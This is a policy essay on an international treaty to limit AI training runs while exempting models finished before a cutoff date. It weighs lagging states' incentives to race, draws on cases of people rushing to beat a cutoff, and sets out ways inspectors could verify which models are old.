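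Owners can copy and share AI models at almost no cost, unlike ships or warheads. The Washington treaty barred its parties from giving or selling warships to foreign navies, and Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons to anyone. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, or the United States could give copies of an exempt model to allies that had never trained one. Such a clause couldn't stop the spread of models whose weights are already public.

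AI models are easy to copy, which also makes compensation simpler. Hughes could satisfy Japan and Britain only by allowing more battleships, which raised the total. A leading AI state could hand over a copy of an exempt model without anyone having to train a new one.

AI models also become outdated far sooner than warships or bomb material. The Washington treaty let navies replace most capital ships after 20 years. Plutonium decays so slowly that a stock from the 1960s is still usable, and a state that had tested a bomb before 1967 remained a nuclear power without doing anything more. Without a treaty, leading AI developers replace their best models within months.

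The NPT's past cutoff date would be much harder to copy in an AI treaty. The NPT entered into force in March 1970, 38 months after its cutoff. An AI treaty that took effect in December 2026 with the same gap would have a cutoff in October 2023. GPT-4 would be exempt, but few if any other models above 10^25 FLOP would be, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the models that now earn them most of their money. Neither the United States nor China would accept that. They would push for a later date, which would give developers a reason to rush, a problem the NPT's drafters avoided by choosing a past date.

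Hughes's method of announcing the freeze and the list together suits AI better. The powers signed 12 weeks after his announcement. In that time, a developer could finish a large training run that was already well under way, so the parties would have to freeze such runs on the day of the announcement or bargain over each one.

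## How a lagging state would weigh signing against catching up

Japan in 1921, India in 1968 and Pakistan since 2009 each had to choose between accepting terms that favoured a stronger rival and continuing to build. A state behind in AI would face a similar choice under a training limit that exempted existing models. It could sign at once with the models it had, or delay while its developers tried to finish a larger model in time to be exempted, and then sign as an equal.

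### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose signing now is worth 60 to the lagging state, counting all the treaty's benefits, such as trade, permitted chips and less danger from other countries' AI. Racing first subtracts 10, for diplomatic damage and spending on computing. If the race succeeds, the state joins with an exempt model as good as the leader's, which is worth 100. If it fails, the state joins late and on worse terms, which is worth 40.

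Let p be the probability that the race succeeds. Racing is worth 100p + 40(1 − p) − 10 on average, which simplifies to 60p + 30. This is less than the 60 from signing now whenever p is below 0.5, so the state signs if it thinks the race would probably fail.

The general rule uses S for the value of signing now, C for success, F for failure and k for the cost of racing. The state signs now if

S > pC + (1 − p)F − k

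or, rearranged, if p < (S − F + k) / (C − F).

A side payment, such as a share of the revenue from exempt models, makes signing more attractive. If it is worth 15 to the lagging state, S rises to 75 and the state signs at any p below 0.75. But the payment has this full effect only if states that race first cannot also claim it.

| Who receives a payment worth 15 | The state signs now if p is below |
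|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 |
| States that sign now | 0.75 |
| States that sign now, and states that race and fail | 0.67 |
| Every state, whenever it joins | 0.50 |

A payment to every member has no effect on when a lagging state signs, because the state gets it whether or not it races to catch up first. A treaty fund would therefore need a deadline for joining.

Leading states could also make racing more expensive. If k rose from 10 to 25, the limit would be 0.75, the same as with a payment to early signers. American controls on chip exports already raise China's costs and reduce its chance of success. They cost Washington less than a payment would, but they also feed China's suspicion that a slowdown is meant to hold it back, which makes signing less attractive.

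### What the example leaves out

The leader can train during the notice period too. Suppose the leader's largest model has used 5×10^26 FLOP of training compute when states announce the treaty, and the lagging state's largest has used 5×10^25. If both sides' runs grow 4.6-fold a year, the pace in Epoch AI's central scenario, they will reach 2.3×10^27 and 2.3×10^26 after a year's notice. The lagging state would pass a line of 10^26 after about five and a half months, but the leader would still have ten times the compute. When the treaty started, each side would also have a more powerful model than it had when the talks ended.

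As the lead grows, success in the race is worth less to the lagging state. If C falls from 100 to 80, the state signs at any p below 0.75. But signing is also worth less, because the leader's exempt model will be further ahead by the cutoff date. If S falls from 60 to 50 at the same time, the threshold returns to 0.5, so the leader cannot count on rushing ahead to persuade others to sign.

The treaty could also collapse if the lagging state races to catch up. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader abandons the treaty when it sees the lagging state racing, and that an open-ended arms race is worth only 20 to the lagging state. The lagging state then signs at any p below about 0.86. This risk would be a strong reason to sign if the state believed in it. China might not, because a treaty without China would be of little use to the United States, so Washington would have good reason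 to overlook some racing. A small state would expect the treaty to go ahead whatever it did.

A government's fear of AI also affects its choice. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expects them to give less weight to their sovereignty. They would count the danger from their own rushed model as part of the cost of racing. If that danger added 20 to the cost, the lagging state would sign at any p below 0.83. However, a small state could get most of a treaty's safety benefits without joining.

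The state could also refuse to join. Pakistan has little prospect of matching India's stock of bomb material, so in the example it would have a low p and should sign a cutoff at once. It refuses because it prefers no treaty to either way of joining. A lagging state therefore signs only if S also exceeds the value of staying out. Under the MIRI draft, that value could be low because outsiders with large chip clusters would risk a hostile response.

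An easier exit would raise S. Finke proposes ending the agreement after five years unless the parties extend it by two, and letting a state leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. A lagging state would then give up large training runs for several years, but not its chance to reach the frontier later. The leader could leave on the same terms, so its promise to the lagging state would also be weaker.

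### How fast a state could catch up

The value of p depends mainly on how much notice the treaty gives. For a state without enough chips installed, the slowest step may be building the data centre. Finke, citing Epoch AI, puts the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at around four months and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site at 12 months. He used these figures to choose a notice period for withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider started building. They are also a lower bound on the time a newcomer would need before a cutoff. The table adds 100 days for a training run.

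| Notice before the cutoff | What a lagging state could finish |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | A run already under way |
| 3 to 7 months | A new run on chips it has already installed |
| 7 to 15 months | A run in a new data centre, if it equalled the fastest build so far |
| More than 15 months | A run at a new gigawatt site, on the fastest planned schedule |

These are best cases, because few governments could match the record for construction and a first attempt at a very large run often goes wrong. The table also leaves out post-training, which can take additional months, though the treaty might count a model as finished without it.

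The number of chips sets another limit. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a cluster of 16 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 11,500 H100s, and a run of 5×10^26 about 58,000. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost about $360 million and $1.8 billion. Real runs get less out of each chip, so these figures are minimums. A state would need a willing seller for the chips, but it would not need a gigawatt site to match a model of Grok-3's size, because even the larger cluster would draw less than 100 megawatts.

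China already has large clusters, so chip controls would do more to raise its cost of racing than to stop a single run. India or Brazil would first have to buy most of the chips, so p would be close to zero for any short notice period. They would probably sign for a modest payment, or stay out if they expected no penalty.

China's chances also depend on its goal. A few months' notice would probably be enough to get an exempt model above 10^26 FLOP, and some Chinese developer may already have trained one that large. Matching the best American model would be much harder, because Chinese models were about six or seven months behind in late 2026 and American companies would keep training during the notice period unless the treaty stopped them.

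Even if American companies stopped and Chinese companies didn't, the gap might not close in seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that if American laboratories held new models back for six more months, their Chinese rivals would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. It concludes that restricting American laboratories' compute or methods would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. So if success means parity, p is probably below one half for China for any notice period under a year.

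### Do people rush to beat a cutoff?

The fear that a long notice period would set off a rush is based on how people have behaved before other limits took effect. The best measurements of this behavior come from studies of American landowners. The Endangered Species Act forbids them to damage the habitat of a protected species that lives on their land, but owners with no protected species on their land can clear it freely.

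Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, studied pine forests in North Carolina, where the protected red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old trees. Under the rules at the time, protecting a single colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies near 1,199 private plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and 1989–90, and controlled for the age, species and value of the trees.

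Lueck and Michael estimated that an owner had a 44.1 per cent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand between the surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171 nearby. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger. Lueck and Michael think that a few owners made large changes while most did nothing. The effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles, perhaps because the law already stopped some of those owners from cutting.

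The woodpecker study measured how owners responded to the risk of a rule that might never reach their land, so it is only indirect evidence of how people respond to an announced date. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report of a closer case. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months in 1999. That effect is much larger than the one they found for woodpeckers, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

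List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, examined more than 60,000 plots around Tucson, Arizona, where the government had mapped critical habitat for a small owl. Owners inside the mapped area developed their land about a year earlier than owners of similar land outside it, and undeveloped plots inside lost value when the map came out. List and colleagues called these results "quite preliminary", but the results agree with the findings from North Carolina.

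Their theory also bears on how to announce a cutoff. Owners have a reason to build sooner if they might lose the right to build at any moment, but if they know they could lose it only on a particular day, they have no reason to act until just before then. An AI developer would have to act earlier than a landowner, because a large training run takes months and would need to finish before the cutoff. The theory implies that governments could cause a rush by discussing a training limit for years without naming a date.

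Fisheries regulators expect the same behaviour. They usually allocate new quotas according to past catches, so boats have a reason to catch more while officials are still deciding. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* notes that there is often a rush to enter a fishery while the council is drawing up a new plan. This is a regulator's experience, not a measurement, and not everyone in the industry agrees. A witness told the Canadian parliament's fisheries committee (transcript on openparliament.ca) that he could not recall owners investing in bigger boats to win a larger quota, because it was too risky. A developer would face a similar risk if it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and the treaty then used an earlier cutoff date.

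The refrigerant industry is closer to AI, because companies there had to build expensive plants in advance. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. China's limit, which took effect in 2024, depends on its average for 2020 to 2022. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) said that some Chinese producers had sped up construction to be ready for the baseline years. In 2019 they added capacity for 170,000 tonnes a year across three HFCs. Earlier quotas had pushed up refrigerant prices, so a producer with a large quota could expect high profits. The magazine didn't estimate how much of this capacity companies would have built anyway.

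A treaty that compensated developers for each model they withdrew could encourage them to train models just to withdraw them. A United Nations scheme created a similar incentive by letting factories earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* reports that producers, most of them in China, deliberately made more of the gas to be paid for destroying it. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped paying for the credits in 2013. A fixed payment to each state would avoid this incentive.

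AI itself offers little evidence so far of how developers would respond to a treaty. No developer is widely known to have rushed out a model to beat the EU's cutoff of 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it. But meeting the cutoff gained a developer only extra time to comply. A permanent right to run a model that nobody else may build would be worth far more.

### Setting a date without starting a rush

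States could choose a cutoff date that has already passed. Nobody can then gain an exemption by racing, so p is zero and racing is worth only 30 in the example. American officials did this when they introduced quotas for halibut and sablefish off Alaska. Their final rule, published in November 1993, gave quota shares only to people whose boats had landed those fish between 1988 and 1990. Anyone else had to buy a share.

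Fishermen who missed out sued and lost on appeal, in the Ninth Circuit's *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996). The judges accepted that a later cutoff would have encouraged people to overfish and invest in boats to earn a bigger quota, when the government was trying to reduce both. But they called the case "troubling and difficult". One plaintiff had fished for halibut from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but had spent the three qualifying years catching salmon elsewhere. He got no quota, even though someone who last fished in 1988 got a share.

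Those fishermen had to accept the rule once they lost in court, but a state can refuse to sign. A past date would take away the exemption for the lagging state's newest models, which may be its best. If this reduced S from 60 to 45, a state that valued staying out at 50 would refuse, although it would have signed a treaty with a later date.

American fisheries councils use a milder measure, the control date, which they announce when they start to consider a limit. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) announced a control date of 1 March 2013 for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska, to discourage speculative entry while a council considered whether to share out fishing rights. Officials said only that they might use the date later, so anyone who entered the fishery after it did so at their own risk.

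A control date would suit AI talks better than a date years in the past. The United States and China could announce one together on the day they opened negotiations, before agreeing on any terms. Their newest models would stay exempt, and a developer that began a huge training run the next day could lose its investment. This would deter developers only if they believed the governments would keep to the date. They might doubt it, because a state that finished a valuable model during the talks would have a strong reason to demand a later date, as Japan did for the battleship Mutsu.

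A freeze during the talks would be stronger, because it would stop developers from starting such runs at all. The HFC case shows that the timing of a freeze matters. China's government stopped companies from adding capacity for the five most widely used HFCs in December 2021, two years before the treaty required a freeze, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. But by then two of the three baseline years were almost over. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* warns that China's limit still leaves it room to increase its emissions. Early construction is only part of the reason, because the baseline formula also includes an allowance for older refrigerants, but a freeze at the start of 2020 would have done more to keep the baseline down.

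A lagging state would have good reason to distrust a freeze on training. The leader would keep its advantage for as long as the talks went on, without conceding anything, so it could gain by prolonging them. Official processes also tend to overrun. The Alaskan quota rule took 379 days from the day the government received the plan, although the law allowed 110. An AI freeze could expire after, say, three months unless every party agreed to renew it, which would give the leader a reason to finish the talks. But each expiry date would also be an opportunity to race, and developers would prepare for it.

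A cap on runs in progress would let developers finish those runs but not begin new ones. To stop companies from starting token runs just before the announcement, the treaty could base each run's allowance on the compute it had used by the day of the announcement, so that no developer could increase its allowance afterward. For example, if runs could finish at no more than four times that compute, a run that had reached 3×10^25 FLOP could continue to 1.2×10^26, while one that had only reached 10^24 would have to stop at 4×10^24.

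The treaty would also need to cap unfinished runs at the training compute of the largest finished model, or the leader could use its own unfinished runs to extend its lead. A lagging state with a large run under way could then come closer to the leader. A state with no large run under way would gain nothing from this and would need a payment instead.

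## Whether anyone could verify which models are old

A treaty can exempt models finished by a certain date only if other states can check which models those were. Otherwise a state could train a model after the cutoff and call it an old one. Scher and colleagues would require states to register their chips but not their models. The closest measure in their plan is a yearly exchange of confidential reports between the United States and China during a preparatory stage. The reports would cover the purpose, capabilities and hardware of each country's most consequential AI systems, but not their weights.

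### Depositing fingerprints

A baseline declaration would require each state that joined to submit a list of its models, as a licensing system would, and also a fingerprint of each set of weights.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, so a state could give a rival the fingerprint of its best model and reveal little more than that the file exists. Nor can anyone build a different model that matches a fingerprint already deposited.

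Later, inspectors would calculate the fingerprint of any model a data centre was running and look for it on the list. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a similar arrangement inside one company. The developer keeps a "model ledger" with a hash of every saved version, and its computers check each model against the ledger when they load it. They also keep their own record of the hashes they have encountered, which would reveal whether someone had removed an entry from the ledger. That system is meant to detect theft, but a treaty could protect its list in the same way by giving every party a copy.

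A match proves that the file existed on the day of the deposit and has not changed since. It does not show how much compute the training took or when the developer trained the model. A file deposited on 1 June could hold a model finished the day before or two years earlier.

The date a state deposits a model's fingerprint therefore matters more than the training date it declares. Scher and colleagues give states 120 days to register their chip clusters. If states also had 120 days after the cutoff to deposit fingerprints, a developer with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time and list the result as an old model. Requiring deposits by the cutoff date would prevent this. Fingerprints reveal so little that governments could exchange them on the day they opened talks and supply the rest of the declaration later.

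Owners rarely leave a model unchanged for long. Even a little post-training alters the weights, so the new file matches nothing on the list. The same happens when a company converts the weights to a less precise number format to make the model cheaper to run. Under the MIRI draft, owners could retrain an old model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. After a few months, inspectors might find that hardly any models matched the list, even if nobody had broken a rule.

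States could register each new version, but inspectors would need to know that it descended from a listed model. This is easiest to check when the update is an adapter, a small extra file that leaves the original weights unchanged. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that certifies which base model and adapter a computer has run, so an inspector could match the base to a listed model and examine only the adapter. For updates that change the weights, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the provider keeps fingerprinted records of intermediate results during fine-tuning. A checker picks some of the records, repeats the calculations and compares the results. An unbroken series of these records could link an updated model to its listed ancestor, but owners would have to keep them even for tiny updates.

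### Checking which model a data centre is running

The owner controls the computers, so it could show inspectors the right fingerprint while running a different model. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip designed to resist tampering by the computer's owner, would make this harder. It calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. If inspectors supply a new random number each time and the signature must cover it, the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

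*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern running models, rates this method "near-term". Several cloud providers already have the hardware, and companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. None of the large services offered it to customers who use their models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a feature.

That estimate assumes a regulator dealing with companies under its own authority, but a treaty inspector would be dealing with a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Scher and colleagues think chips that could reliably report on their own work remotely are two to five years away. China would also have to trust signatures from chips that an American company designed.

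*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this mistrust. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all the traffic, and the owner would store the traffic. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the owner to produce the data behind them in a secure facility. Computers there would put the recorded questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones, without showing the data to the inspectors. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, however much traffic there was.

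An unlisted model would usually give different answers from the listed one, so this method could separate new models from old ones in use. But Cankaya and colleagues leave the comparison to other researchers, and it is difficult because a model does not always give exactly the same answer twice. Their device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre through the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the work itself. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

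### Telling use from training

Chips that run a listed model could also be training a new one. Training needs faster connections between chips than running a model does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could allow fast links only within groups of, say, 128 chips. The links between groups would be fast enough to carry text to customers but too slow for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, and inspectors would need physical access but not the company's code.

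Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips draw, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that uses several kinds of data to classify workloads did well with cooperative cloud customers, but nobody had systematically tested it on operators who disguised their work.

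Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran such a test in November. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained software on permitted work so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier studies that he describes had trained software on forbidden work instead. They reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent against one disguise that was not in the training data.

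The result is encouraging, but the test was small. The model had 168 million weights, at least a thousand times fewer than current systems, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest first recording. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording permitted work, the monitor can miss later training. A baseline declaration has the same weakness, because any model that a state gets onto the list at the start counts as old.

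### Reconstructing an old training run

All these tools work only from the day they are installed, so to check how much compute a model took before the treaty, inspectors would need the developer's logs, saved copies of the model, data and code. They could rerun the training between two successive copies and see whether the result is close to the second.

Even a partial check would take a lot of computation. Rerunning 1 per cent of a 5×10^26 FLOP run would take 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's limit for a whole model, and would occupy 1,000 H100s for about two months. The check would also need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A developer that had deleted its saved copies could not take part.

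An easier check is to compare the developer's declared runs with how much computing its chips could have done. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 20,000 H100s can perform about 6×10^26 operations in a year. If the declared runs add up to 4×10^26, the other 2×10^26 went into experiments, serving customers or an undeclared model. Developers run many experiments, so the remainder would often be large enough to hide a model. Scher and Thiergart propose this kind of accounting for monitoring future work, where operators can record what each chip does from the start.

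Public models are easier to date, because customers know when they could first use them. For an unreleased model, like the three that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026, outsiders can rely only on the company's statements and records.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint of the loaded weights | Which listed model is running | Two to three years under a mandate, according to *Beyond Training*; doubtful against a state |
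| Fingerprinting all traffic | Whether answers came from the declared model | A design, with the comparison still unsolved |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That a large training run is impractical | Minor changes to existing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Measuring a chip's current | Whether the chip is training | Kimpson tested one chip |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the developer's account of it is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

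Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. They were more confident about interviews and whistleblower protection, which governments could arrange at once. These would work well for establishing a model's age, since dozens or hundreds of employees usually know when a large model was finished.

### Chips that inspectors do not know about

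Inspectors can check fingerprints only on computers they know about. Scher and colleagues would require each state to submit a register of its clusters within the 120 days and update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number of every AI chip. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that if the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling, inspectors would first lose the ability to find existing chips that a state had not declared, since a smaller site gives off fewer signs. They could still watch known chips and track new ones, because few companies can make them. Outsiders can find most sites with about 10,000 H100s if nobody hides them, but their chances drop sharply for smaller sites. The table compares this with the number of chips that a four-month run would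 need at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Line | H100s needed for a four-month run | Chance of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 10,000 | Good, if nobody hides it |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 | Much lower |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 100 | Very low |

Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on one study of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search. If states track all new chips, they need to search this thoroughly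 only once, when the treaty begins.

A state with a hidden site could train a new model in secret, but a list of model fingerprints that closed on the cutoff date would limit how it could use the model. The state could not sell the model openly or run it in a monitored data centre, because the model would not match any fingerprint on the list. The state might try to register the model as an update of an old one, so the rules for updates need as much care as the list itself.

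The MIRI draft would let a party that suspected a hidden site request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

### How inspectors tested the first nuclear declarations

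Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem when a state without nuclear weapons joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The state must declare its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether the declaration is correct and complete.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon site. Plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

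American satellite pictures also suggested that North Korea had hidden two waste sites that might have revealed how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which Scher and colleagues cite to show how much inspectors depend on intelligence from states. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never established how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

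Inspectors had more success verifying South Africa's declaration. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and listed its enriched uranium that October, without mentioning the nuclear weapons it had built and dismantled. Inspectors compared the list with the operating records of its enrichment plant. Their first calculations suggested that the plant might have produced more than South Africa had declared, but further work on the records resolved the difference. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six bombs. The IAEA then examined the dismantling records and the weapons sites, and concluded that it had no reason to doubt the list.

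Inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration because they could date plutonium from the americium that builds up in it. Model weights contain no similar evidence of their age, so a deposit on the cutoff date would have to provide it. With a cooperative state, an AI inspector could hope for something closer to South Africa's case, where good production records and wide access made up for the lack of outside observation in earlier years. South Africa's first list also left out its bombs, because it had to cover only the nuclear material. A register of models should therefore cover how each model was made and what else the developer has trained, including models it has since deleted.

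### How much checking each policy needs

Deletion would need the most verification. Inspectors would have to be sure that the list of models was complete and that no copy survived, and an owner who wanted to keep a model would have a reason to leave it off the list. A freeze would be much easier to check, since any change to a listed file would be a violation and inspectors could detect every change by comparing the file's fingerprint with the original. Inspectors could check withdrawal from sale by trying to buy access, but they couldn't tell whether the owner still used the model privately.

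Under after-the-fact licensing, owners would have to list their commercial models to keep selling them. This requirement could miss models that owners used only internally and expected to fail the test. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the version in use was the one they had tested, so licensing would depend more on signed fingerprints, or some substitute, than the other policies would.

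A catch-up allowance depends on how much compute past training runs used, which can't be determined from a model's fingerprint. If lagging states may train up to the level of the leaders' largest model, the leaders gain by understating that model's compute, and a lagging state may gain by understating its own models' compute to qualify. Inspectors would have to reconstruct old runs to settle such disputes, because outside estimates of compute are too rough. Catch-up runs would be easier to verify, since inspectors could install their equipment before training began.

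An incomplete list causes the fewest problems under a plain exemption. If the treaty treats every unlisted model as new, a state that leaves one off loses the right to run it, so it has a reason to list everything. Inspectors who find an unlisted model don't have to work out its age. The rule would, however, exclude open-weight models that nobody listed because their developers had closed down or belonged to a state outside the treaty. The treaty body could prevent this by downloading the public files before the cutoff and depositing the fingerprints itself.
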